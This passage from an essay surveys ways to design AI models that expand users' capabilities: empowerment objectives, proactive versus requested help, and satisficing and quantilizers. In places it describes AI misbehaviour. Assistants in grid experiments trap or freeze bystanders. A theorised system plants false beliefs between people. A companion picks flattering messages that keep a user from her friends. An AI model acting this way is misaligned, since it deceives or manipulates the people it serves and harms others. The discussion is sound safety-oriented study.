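A designer applying these ideas would start from what users want to do and work back to features. *CARE* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for tools that provide information on sexual and reproductive health. Designers first choose a conception of well-being, then identify the functionings it involves, the capabilities these require, the conversion factors that could get in the way and finally the resources the tool should supply. For the student, the functioning might be spending evenings with people she likes. To do that, she must be able to get to a club and feel able to return, and the obstacles are the last bus, the membership fee and her nerves. The designer would let her filter clubs by travel time and cost, and have the assistant explain what happens on a first visit, rather than give her a longer list.

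The assistant also has to find out about obstacles that users do not mention, since people rarely explain circumstances they live with every day. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 400 fictional requests for help based on human rights reports. In one scenario, a PhD student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the constraint may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether it recognised the person's situation and whether the person could act on its advice. Every model scored lower on giving usable advice than on recognising the situation, by 24 per cent on average. The gap was 5 per cent for the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, but no model averaged above 3.1 for the safety of its advice.

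No real users followed the advice, and constraints such as statelessness are far harsher than a missed bus. But the results suggest that recognising an obstacle is not enough to produce usable advice. When someone is looking for a club, the assistant could ask which evenings, distances and prices would work before recommending any.

By default, an opportunity should be easy to notice and take no effort to refuse. The assistant might mention the club once and send no reminder unless the student asks for one. When she gets stuck on a song, Ferdman's account supports offering to explain the chord first. Users who care only about the words could get a finished chord progression with one tap.

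The designer would let the student decide which opportunities to take up. The assistant would not enrol her in a club or message its members in her name, and the designer would not count a skipped evening as a failure. This makes success harder to measure because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. A team could ask users whether they could have gone to the club if they had wanted to, and what would have stopped them, though a team that has attendance figures will be tempted to use those instead.

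### Hard cases

A student who reads about a club and stays in to write has still had the opportunity to go. But if a thousand users read about clubs and none goes, the designer should suspect an obstacle, perhaps a fee or a button that people overlook. Asking users may not be enough to reveal it. Sen documented that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, and someone who has been lonely for years might likewise say she doesn't mind. The designer can remove an obstacle without pressing anyone to go. Some opportunities, though, go unused because they add little to what people can do, as a tenth chess app would.

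A companion that is available every night is a harder case because it seems to leave the student's other options open on any given Thursday, when she can still go to the club, but could reduce them over a year. In that time, it could change what London and Heidari's model holds fixed. She might get less practice at talking to strangers, and the club may close if other members also stay at home with their companions. London and Heidari confine the model to the time of the interaction, though they acknowledge that the choice of time span is an ethical matter. Ferdman's account suits this case better because it covers how an inviting action becomes a habit and then a shared practice. Trials are needed to find out whether companions displace friends, but the hour clearly matters, since a companion competes with the club at eight on a Thursday and with very little at three in the morning.

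Philosophers also disagree about who should draw up the list of capabilities. Nussbaum defends a list of ten for every human being, though she allows it to be revised and lets people decide locally how to apply it. Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list that theorists have chosen without public discussion. He speaks of what people "have reason to value", a phrase scholars interpret differently. It might mean what a person has concluded is valuable, what she would value after proper reflection or public deliberation, or what is objectively valuable whether she values it or not. Under the last reading, a company could credit its assistant with providing opportunities that its users do not want.

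The choice of list also affects what evaluators notice. Zhong and colleagues started from Nussbaum's ten capabilities but left play and relations with other species out of their evaluation. That may be reasonable for a health tool, but a team evaluating a general assistant the same way could easily miss a decline in play. London and Heidari's two standards suggest a compromise in which a short common list sets the minimum and each user's own goals guide everything above it. This suits play fairly well, because the common list would only need to include the ability to play, and each person could decide whether to play chess. Someone would still have to set the thresholds, and a company that did so alone would be deciding for all its users without the public discussion that Sen asks for.

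### Assistants designed or evaluated in this way

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed assistant designed around capabilities in Sen's and Nussbaum's sense. London and Heidari leave applying their model to real designs to future work.

Zhong and colleagues evaluated three existing tools in terms of capabilities, with 12 participants: Layla's Got You, a sexual health chatbot that does not use a large language model; ChatGPT, running the 4o mini model; and Google Search. The same features, including tone, response format and how a tool organised its sources, expanded capabilities for some participants and constrained them for others. The effects also varied with participants' professional background, gender identity and familiarity with AI. Average scores for accuracy or ease of use would have hidden these differences. With only 12 participants, the study can show that such differences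 occur but not how common they are, and it concerned health information rather than friendship or play.

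## Empowerment: training a system to keep a person's options open

Researchers usually have to ask people whether they had a real opportunity, but developers who want to train a system to provide opportunities need a measure that a computer can calculate. One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can influence which future states come about. Unlike a capability, empowerment doesn't require judging which of those states are worth having.

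Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a motive for artificial agents with no set task. Researchers later applied it to people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) mentions an early proposal by Christoph Salge and Polani to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with a combination of three rules of thumb, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high.

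### Counting options in bits

The definition treats a person's actions as signals that she sends into the world, and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. The mutual information between the two, I(A; S′), is the number of bits an observer learns about the later state S′ from knowing her action A. This depends on how often she chooses each action, so empowerment is the highest value that any pattern of choices could give:

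Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is the probability of each action. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. It measures the agent's potential influence, because the agent need not actually choose actions with the probabilities that achieve the maximum, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013).

Suppose the student can go to eight places on a Thursday evening, and each choice reliably takes her to a different one. The mutual information is the observer's uncertainty about where she will be, minus the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows her choice, which is zero here. The initial uncertainty is greatest when all eight places are equally likely, which gives a maximum of log₂ 8 = 3 bits that her assistant can raise or lower.

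| What the assistant does | Result | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Eight places, each reliably reachable | 3 bits |
| Finds a late bus | Sixteen places, each reliably reachable | 4 bits |
| Books a careless taxi firm | The eight places form four pairs, and the driver picks at random within the pair | 2 bits |
| Commits her to the chess club with no way out | One place, whatever she does | 0 bits |

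With the taxi, she might still end up in any of the eight places, but knowing her choice leaves one bit of uncertainty about where she will go. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as a measure of both the variety of outcomes and the person's control over them.

A designer must also decide how far ahead to look and which states to distinguish. If the model of the world distinguishes between cinema seats, a choice of eight seats is worth 3 bits, as much as a choice of eight ways to spend the evening.

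### Helping without inferring goals

Many assistive systems first infer what a person wants from her behaviour, and then help her get it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that this is difficult because people act against their own goals, do not always know them, and change their minds. A system that optimises for the wrong goal can do harm. An assistant that maximises empowerment does not need to infer the goal. If a box blocks a corridor, moving it helps the student whether she is going to the kitchen or the front door. The assistant only has to know what actions she can take and where they lead.

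Channel capacity is hard to compute outside very small worlds, so Myers and colleagues use "effective empowerment", which replaces the maximum with the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour:

E = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state, s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later moments count for less. To estimate it, they train one model to predict later states using the person's action and another to predict them without the action. The assistant earns a reward when knowing the action improves the prediction, because the action must have made a difference.

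They tested the method on simulated people. In a grid world where the assistant moved blocks out of a walker's way, it matched an earlier empowerment method by Du and colleagues when there were two blocks. With more blocks, the earlier method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, the new assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the simulated cook's reward.

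Myers and colleagues also prove that √E ≤ (β/e)·J if the assistant looks far enough ahead. Here E is the person's empowerment, J is her average reward across all the goals she might have, β measures how reliably she chooses better actions, and e is the base of natural logarithms. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on her average reward. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable in the long run. Because the bound applies only to the average, it doesn't guarantee her any reward on a particular goal, even one she cares about far more than the rest.

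### The Empower method

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often start well and then write a large block based on a wrong guess, which the programmer has to repair. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before the guess:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
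2. Have a language model calculate how probable the actual continuation is, given only the code before the cut.
3. Keep the longest stretch of the continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

The method picks the largest i for which −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η, where a token is a word or part of one and η sets the threshold. With η = 0.32, the i tokens together must have a probability of more than about 80 per cent. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, the first three together have a probability of 92 per cent and all four only 37 per cent. The assistant therefore learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer, who probably has a decision to make there.

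Writing predictable text gives the programmer little empowerment, because a token cannot carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the token itself. She therefore loses little influence if the assistant writes that text for her. But unpredictable text isn't always important. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

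Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others. In each test, one of two language models played the programmer, and the same model had written the solutions used to train the assistant. In every combination of assistant and simulated programmer, Empower solved more problems than the best alternative, by 2 to 11 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, for example, it solved 17.6 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative.

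The tests also showed that the share of suggestions a programmer accepts is a poor measure of how much an assistant helps. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens, and only 32 per cent from the Empower version. Yet it solved 28 per cent of the problems with Empower and 16 per cent with the untrained assistant.

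Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a Python problem without knowing which was which. One had the empowerment training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
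| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant in 61 per cent of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The human study is good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence for the theory, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long and people may simply like short suggestions. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. At η = 4, a suggestion qualifies if its total probability is above one in sixteen, so it can still contain quite a few surprises. The questionnaire also had no question about whether participants felt they had made the important decisions themselves, which matters most for a songwriter or anyone else with a project of their own.

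### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so her team has trouble meeting. They define bystander disempowerment as the bystander's effective empowerment with a reference assistant minus the bystander's effective empowerment with the trained assistant. In their experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

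The experiment used 400 generated layouts of a five-by-five grid in which a user and a bystander walk towards changing goals and boxes block their way. One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped her reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises empowerment | Infers the goal |
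| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. The assistant that inferred goals froze bystanders who came near the user, probably because their movements interfered with the goal it had inferred. The empowerment assistant gained less from doing so, since its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. In these tests, avoiding goal inference therefore made a powerful assistant safer for bystanders, but it still harmed them in more than a quarter of layouts. The people were path-planning programs, so the percentages can't be applied to homes or offices.

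Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often.

### A fair aggregate

A sum can hide one person's loss behind another's gain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different aggregate. They first replace channel capacity with a measure based on possible goals, where a goal is any set of states a person might want to bring about. C is the probability that the person would reach a given goal if she had it, discounted for delay. Her individual power is then

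I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all her possible goals.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so two goals she can reach for certain count for more than four that each depend on a coin toss. If she can choose among eight goals and reach any of them for certain, she again has 3 bits. Present power across everyone is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people,

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose the assistant's choices also affect the student's flatmate, and ξ is 1.

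| | Student | Flatmate | Sum | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
| The assistant favours the student | 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |
| The assistant evens things out | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 |

Maximising the sum would favour the second row, while maximising P would favour the third. With ξ = 2, giving unlimited power to three people who had one bit each could not offset taking another person's last bit. A final step combines P over all future moments, giving extra weight to times and outcomes in which people have little power. The system then favours high-scoring actions but does not always take the highest-scoring one, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

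Heitzig and Potham derive the formulas from axioms. They assume, for example, that everyone counts equally and that moving power from a stronger to a weaker person is an improvement. The system also needs a model of how the world works and of how people with any given goal would behave, including their mistakes. Because the model includes mistakes, the system has a reason not to overwhelm people with options. Maximising channel capacity would mean giving the student the longest possible list of chess clubs, but under the new measure a list can be so long that the student picks badly and loses power.

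The proposal is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests to later work. They also warn that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. For instance, it might tell each of two shy club members that the other had been asking after them. They might well become friends, but each would at first trust in goodwill that the assistant had invented.

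### Promises, children and long projects

People often find meaning in things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues describe this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. They point out that a family that has a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children.

An empowerment measure can easily accommodate some long projects if it covers a long enough period. If the student spends a year of evenings practising the guitar, she has fewer options now but can play more music later. But many projects never create enough new options to replace the ones given up. Someone who spends ten years recording the mosses of one valley may end up able to do little that she couldn't do before.

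Promises cause a different problem. Suppose the student promises to spend every Thursday for a year with two bandmates. She can still physically go to all eight places, so a model that tracks only her whereabouts still gives her 3 bits and counts breaking the promise as another option. If the designer excludes the places she could go only by breaking her word, she has 0 bits, and the assistant has a reason to talk her out of promising. The fair aggregate might score the promise favorably because her bandmates can now plan rehearsals, but that score would reflect only the options the promise creates, and she may keep it because they are her friends.

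The fair aggregate can make matters worse for a child, because each person adds a positive term to the sum inside P, and a larger sum means a lower P. Two parents with 3 bits each have a P of 2 when ξ is 1. If the designer adds a child with 1 bit to the sum, P falls to 0.42, even if the parents lose nothing. P is still only 1.42 when the child has grown up and also has 3 bits. The proposal takes the set of people as given, and Heitzig and Potham expect large-scale uses to raise problems of population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people.

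Play also depends on giving up options. A golfer, for example, agrees not to carry the ball to the hole, and an assistant that removed every obstacle would ruin the game.

Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, so it is zero for any decision a person always makes the same way. If the student goes to band practice every Thursday without fail, for example, her choice tells an observer nothing new. *Active Inference* (2026) makes the same point about a simulated agent that loves cheese, whose empowerment would always be zero if measured by its actual choices. The Empower method has a related weakness outside programming. If the student ends every letter to an old friend with the same joke, the joke is the sort of text the assistant would learn to write for her, though her friend would presumably like it to come from her.

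### Weights and goals the user sets

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the system learns which goals a person has and gives them more weight. Suppose the student has eight possible goals, one of which is to record an album. If she keeps her Thursdays free, she has a 20 per cent chance of finishing the album and a 100 per cent chance of reaching any of the other seven goals she chooses. If she commits to the band, her chance of finishing the album rises to 80 per cent, but she can no longer reach the other goals. With ζ = 2 and equal weights, the sum inside the logarithm is 7.04 if she stays free and 0.64 if she commits. The assistant would support the commitment only if the album had more than 62.5 per cent of the total weight.

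Weighting can therefore fix the measure only if the assistant is fairly sure what she wants. It still has to infer her goals from behaviour that may look the same whether she is starting her life's work or trying out a hobby. If it waits for stronger evidence, it will discourage commitments at the beginning, when people most need support.

She could instead tell the assistant that Thursdays are for the band. It would then treat the commitment as fixed and keep her options open elsewhere, for example by finding a chess club that meets on Tuesdays. The assistant doesn't have to infer anything, and she can change her mind. But this covers only the commitments she has put into words, and people often discover what they are committed to by noticing what they keep doing. An assistant that doesn't know about a commitment should at least not treat it as a problem to solve.

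A designer could also change what counts against the assistant. Yang and colleagues' comparison holds people's behaviour fixed and measures only the difference the assistant makes. Applied to the user herself, it would penalise the assistant for signing her up for something she couldn't leave, but not for a promise she would have made anyway. It would still penalise the assistant for helping her apply to adopt a child, because that help would make her more likely to end up with fewer options. To avoid this, the designer would have to exempt help she asks for. Empowerment would then guide only what the assistant does on its own initiative, such as moving boxes out of corridors and leaving decisions reversible.

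## Help that waits to be asked

An assistant that helps the student only when she asks does not have to guess which of her commitments matter to her. Such help is user-initiated, as opposed to proactive help, which the system starts on its own.

She can also ask in advance. If she tells the assistant at breakfast to remind her about band practice, the evening reminder is still user-initiated. But a request covers only what she asked for. If she asks for a rhyme for "harbour" and the assistant writes a new second verse, the verse is proactive help.

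### Four degrees of initiative

*What counts as proactive?* criticizes researchers for calling both reminders and recommendations "proactive" even when the systems behind them work quite differently. It helps to separate four degrees of initiative.

| Degree | What the system does | When the student is stuck on a chord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | Shows nothing until she opens it and asks | The assistant stays closed on her phone |
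| Available | Shows that help exists, then waits | A help button sits beside the chord sheet |
| Offering | Suggests help and waits for a yes | A message asks if she would like a suggestion |
| Acting | Gives help without waiting | A chord appears in the empty bar |

Help is user-initiated if the system is silent or merely available, and proactive if it offers or acts. Some products fall between offering and acting because they do the work unasked but let the user ignore the result. GitHub Copilot generates code without a prompt, and Gmail's Smart Compose fills in sentences as people type (Harari and Amir, 2025, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*). Outside work, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in 2025 to prepare a daily briefing without waiting for a question, and some AI companions send the first message.

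### Why it might matter who starts

When a student writes a song, deciding when she is stuck and what sort of help she wants is part of the work. If an AI suggests a chord whenever she pauses, she never learns whether she would have found one herself. If it waits for her to ask, she controls when help arrives and what it is for, though a song would still not be hers if she asked the AI to write the whole thing.

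In a game, even an offer of help can spoil some of the challenge. If a chess app offers a hint only when there is a winning move on the board, the student can infer from the offer that there is something to find, which is often most of the hint. A help button that is always there avoids this problem because it appears whether or not there is a winning move.

Unrequested help can also imply that the person is not up to the job. Harari and Amir take this idea from research on colleagues, where unsolicited help can cause "self-threat", an experience that challenges someone's sense of being good or successful. A person may value the help and still dislike what accepting it seems to imply about her.

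### Experiments with imagined help

Much of the evidence for self-threat comes from vignettes, in which people read or watch a scenario and report how they would react. In Harari and Amir's first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation. In the scenario, they either asked for help or saw a message pop up that began "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

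| Helper | Who starts | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague | The worker | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | The colleague | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | The worker | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from both helpers, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague, Taylor. With ChatGPT, who initiated the help accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in self-threat. When participants had asked for help, they found ChatGPT more threatening than Taylor, so an assistant that waits to be asked removes only part of the problem.

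The second experiment compared offering help with giving it unasked. Another 571 workers imagined a PowerPoint add-on that helped on request, offered to help, or produced a draft presentation without asking. Self-threat averaged 2.47 on request, 2.93 after an offer and 2.84 when the add-on acted unasked. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear evidence that asking permission made unrequested help less threatening. Harari and Amir caution that the scenarios also differed in how they framed the help, and that participants reported intentions, not behaviour. The difference between an offer and an act may still matter for the student, because an offer lets her refuse a chord before she has heard it.

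Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, asked 92 people to imagine writing code and taking longer than usual. Some imagined asking an AI agent to take over. Others imagined the agent telling them it had noticed how long they were taking, then volunteering its help. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the agent made them doubt their skills and understanding. This loss of competence-based self-esteem averaged 3.45 when they had asked for help and 4.21 when the agent volunteered. Satisfaction with the system averaged 4.23 when they had asked and 3.14 when the agent volunteered. People who knew more about AI lost more self-esteem when the help was unrequested.

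The agent in this scenario offered to help and started only if the programmer typed "YES". But the offer came with a remark about the programmer's slowness, which could hurt on its own. In both versions, the agent would finish the whole task and share the code without letting the programmer review it. A tactful offer to write one small function might do much less damage.

In *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) ran an experiment with 199 software developers and found that unrequested help increased self-threat only if the agent was more competent than the developer. In *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) ran a vignette experiment with 135 people and found a larger increase in self-threat when the task was important to a person's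 identity. The student would presumably mind unrequested help with her songs more than with her electricity bill. If Adam and colleagues are right, she would also mind it more as assistants improve.

*The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reports a video experiment in which competence mattered in a similar way. Fifty people watched four versions of a team meeting in which an AI system called TAI advised the team lead from a small device on the table. TAI gave either good or poor advice, and either waited until someone said its name or kept interjecting. Half the participants answered as if they were the team lead. When TAI gave good advice, this half rated the lead's confidence in his own abilities at 5.79 out of 7 if it waited and 4.21 if it interjected, and his sense of responsibility at 5.72 and 4.53. When TAI gave poor advice, his sense of responsibility hardly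 changed, at 5.41 and 5.45.

Across all 50 participants, the job also seemed less meaningful when a competent TAI interjected, but interjecting made no clear difference when TAI was incompetent. Some participants said the lead had become "TAI's assistant".

Territoriality, which Ghosh and colleagues count as a form of ownership, fell the most, from 5.48 to 2.19 when a competent TAI became proactive. But their questionnaire defines territoriality partly as reluctance to share information, and a team lead who becomes less reluctant to share has not obviously lost anything. The proactive TAI also interrupted the lead repeatedly in front of colleagues. One quiet suggestion to someone working alone could have a very different effect.

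### Experiments with real use

People who actually wrote with a proactive system reacted more favourably. Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (*AToM CoWriter*, 2026) built a tool for writing short stories that steps in when the writer hasn't typed for 20 seconds. It chooses up to three of fourteen kinds of support, prepares suggestions in the background and marks them with a small badge. Eleven engineers each wrote one story with this tool and another with a chat assistant they had to prompt. They felt significantly more able to express themselves with the proactive tool, and their sense of owning the story did not fall significantly. One explained, "It's me who accepts, chooses, and fixes the weird parts."

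With 11 participants, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate drop in ownership. The proactive tool also spared writers from composing prompts, so its benefits may have come from that rather than from offering help unasked.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that people who have not put effort into a prompt may find it easier to throw away the result. If so, asking has a drawback that is missing from the argument for waiting, because a songwriter who has spent ten minutes explaining what she wants may feel obliged to use what she gets.

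Some writers disliked the interventions. One said they wanted to focus and that "the thought process itself has value". Another appreciated suggestions about phrasing but felt unrequested ideas about the story's theme invaded "my territory". The tool's timer could not distinguish a writer who was stuck from one who was thinking.

Timing also mattered in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, a field study in which 15 software developers used a proactive assistant for five days. They engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions made at natural breaks, such as just after committing a code change, and dismissed 62 per cent of those made mid-task. Well-timed suggestions took them 45 seconds to interpret on average, compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested. Developers may save their requests for harder problems, though, so the difference is not necessarily an advantage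 of proactive help.

People also differ in how much initiative they want from a system. *Improving User Experience with FAICO* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people high in openness favoured proactive AI, while less extraverted people preferred AI that waited. It also cites findings that proactive systems annoy people when they interrupt creative work.

### People who do not ask

Help that users must ask for is of no use to someone who never asks. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which students practised maths with Khanmigo, an AI tutor configured to coach them instead of giving answers. Although 96 per cent of these students tried it at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on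 suggested prompts. The students' gains resembled those from the same practice platform without AI.

In *Should AI Ask First?*, Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues (2026) compared an AI mentor that waited to be asked with one that spoke first. In their experiment, 81 learners watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities based on evidence. The proactive mentor asked short questions at natural breaks, such as the start of a chapter, and held back for a while if the learner had just used it, according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich (*Should AI Ask First?*, 2026).

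| | Mentor waits | Mentor speaks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of messages | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Learners who never used the mentor | 31.8% | 8.1% |
| Off-topic messages | 6.8% | 2.0% |

The proactive mentor reached people who would not otherwise have used it, and some of them began to accept help in a way that Otmani and colleagues never saw in the other group. But learners did not gain significantly more knowledge with it, and the small difference favoured the mentor that waited. Learners with the waiting mentor also felt they had more choice and control. One short session may be too little for better use of help to improve learning, so the experiment leaves open whether the loss of control was worth it.

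A system can take the initiative and still leave the work to the person. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), 400 adults practised writing equations for the dimensions of fences. After each attempt, they received the correct answer, a general explanation, a personalised explanation of any error, or a conversation with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions and withheld the answer. Learners who talked to the tutor corrected 64 per cent of their errors during the conversation. On later, similar questions, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than learners who had read explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long.

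The experiment shows that a system can speak first without taking over the task. If the student has misread a chord chart, for example, the assistant could ask her to check the third string and let her find the mistake herself. But since nobody in the experiment had to ask for feedback, the result isn't evidence that stepping in works better than waiting.

Such a system does not need to send messages often. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), an AI tutor analysed the written work of 40 learners and could send messages without being asked. It stayed quiet after 96 per cent of its 5,047 analyses. Nearly all of the 167 unrequested messages it delivered were about errors, and eight learners received none.

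Waiting also works better for some people than for others. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) argues that systems that respond only to prompts can strengthen experienced users' self-direction but risk widening inequality, because they favour people who already have digital skills and can monitor their own thinking. An experienced songwriter can ask for a way back to the home key, but a beginner may only know that the ending sounds wrong, or may not notice.

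### When to wait and when to speak

Waiting to be asked protects a personal good when the person can tell that she needs help, knows where to get it and loses little by asking later. These conditions usually hold when the student is writing a song at her desk, so the assistant should wait until she asks, however long she stares at the page. During a chess game it should not even offer help, unless she has chosen a training mode that includes hints.

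Waiting to be asked fails a learner when she can't see the problem or is about to miss her chance to act. She may have practised a chord wrongly for a week because she misread the chart, and she can't ask about a mistake she doesn't know she is making. If sign-up for a songwriting group she has never heard of closes on Friday, an assistant that waits for her to ask on Saturday will tell her too late. In such cases, a single message at a natural break is only a small burden, even if it threatens her self-esteem somewhat.

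Loneliness is harder to judge. A lonely person may not ask for help because she is embarrassed, or because it never occurs to her that an assistant could find her a club. A single offer to look for places to meet people lets her accept help without having to ask, and she can ignore it. But an AI companion that writes every evening to say it has missed her competes with the people she might have seen. The experiments described here all concern work, study or writing, and none measured friendship, so they are weak evidence about either kind of message.

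Harari and Amir suggest letting users choose how much initiative a system may take for each task. The student might want it to say nothing about her songs unless she asks, but to warn her when a sign-up is about to close. This fits the idea that she should run her own projects, and it means she has asked for any later warnings. It works less well for a newcomer, who doesn't yet know what she might miss and will probably keep the default.

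For such a person, the assistant could offer help occasionally at first, then less often as she learns to ask. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* examines a similar policy in classrooms, where human tutors approach the weaker students and wait for the stronger ones to ask. But the assistant would have to judge who is struggling. If it misjudged a capable songwriter, its offer would suggest that it doubted her ability, which is what makes unrequested help unwelcome.

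## Restraint and satisficing: when an assistant should do less

An assistant that waits to be asked still has to decide how much to do once the student asks. It can stop when a result is good enough, limit how hard it pursues the result, or choose what to do without considering that result. In the first two cases it is still aiming at the result, though people tend to call all three restraint.

### Good enough, limited force and no target

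The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for the way people choose when they cannot compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, may settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. A satisficing AI system would stop searching once an option passed a threshold. It would have no reason to look for extreme options, but it might still choose one, because the highest-scoring option passes the threshold too.

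Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she described in *Quantilizers* (2016), limits the force of selection. It starts from a base distribution, γ, which gives the probability that some reasonably trusted process, such as a person doing the same job, would take each action. The system ranks the actions by its measure and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks among them at random, in the proportions that γ gives them:

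Q(a) = γ(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any cost c that cannot be negative, this gives a limit on the expected cost:

E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c]

The limit holds even for hidden costs, which the measure misses and the designer never thought of.

Suppose the student also chats with an AI companion in the evenings. It drafts 1,000 possible messages, all equally likely under the base distribution, and a model predicts her mood after each one on a scale from 0 to 10. Five of the messages would put her off going to the chess club, perhaps by telling her that nobody there will understand her as well as the companion does. The predicted scores don't reflect this harm because the model only predicts how she will feel tonight.

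| How the companion chooses | Messages it might send | Chance of a harmful message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, ignoring mood | All 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Highest predicted mood | The top one | 0% or 100% |
| First message it finds that scores at least 7, searching in random order | The 300 that reach 7 | At most 1.7% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | The top 100, each with a probability of 1% | At most 5% |

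The quantilizer can send harmful messages at up to ten times the base rate, and it reaches that limit if all five harmful messages are in the top 100. This could easily happen here, since flattery of this kind probably cheers her up for an evening. The satisficing companion is safer only because its threshold is looser and it searches at random, which makes it equivalent to a quantilizer with q = 0.3. If it tried the messages with the highest predicted scores first, it could send a harmful one every time.

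Both rules still target her mood. The quantilizer's choice has an average rank of about 50, compared with about 500 for a random choice. If compliments raise her predicted mood more than practical advice does, she will get a lot of compliments. Predicted mood stops affecting the choice only when q is 1, meaning the companion keeps all 1,000 messages.

A companion that does not target her mood at all would respond to what she wrote. If she said she was nervous about Thursday, it might explain what usually happens on a first visit, even though a compliment would score higher. It could still notice that she was upset and be kind about it, but it wouldn't choose its words to raise a score.

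Taylor's limit also depends heavily on the base distribution. If the 1,000 drafts come from a companion trained to keep people talking, perhaps 200 of them would discourage her from going out. The limit then guarantees nothing, because ten times 20 per cent is more than 100 per cent.

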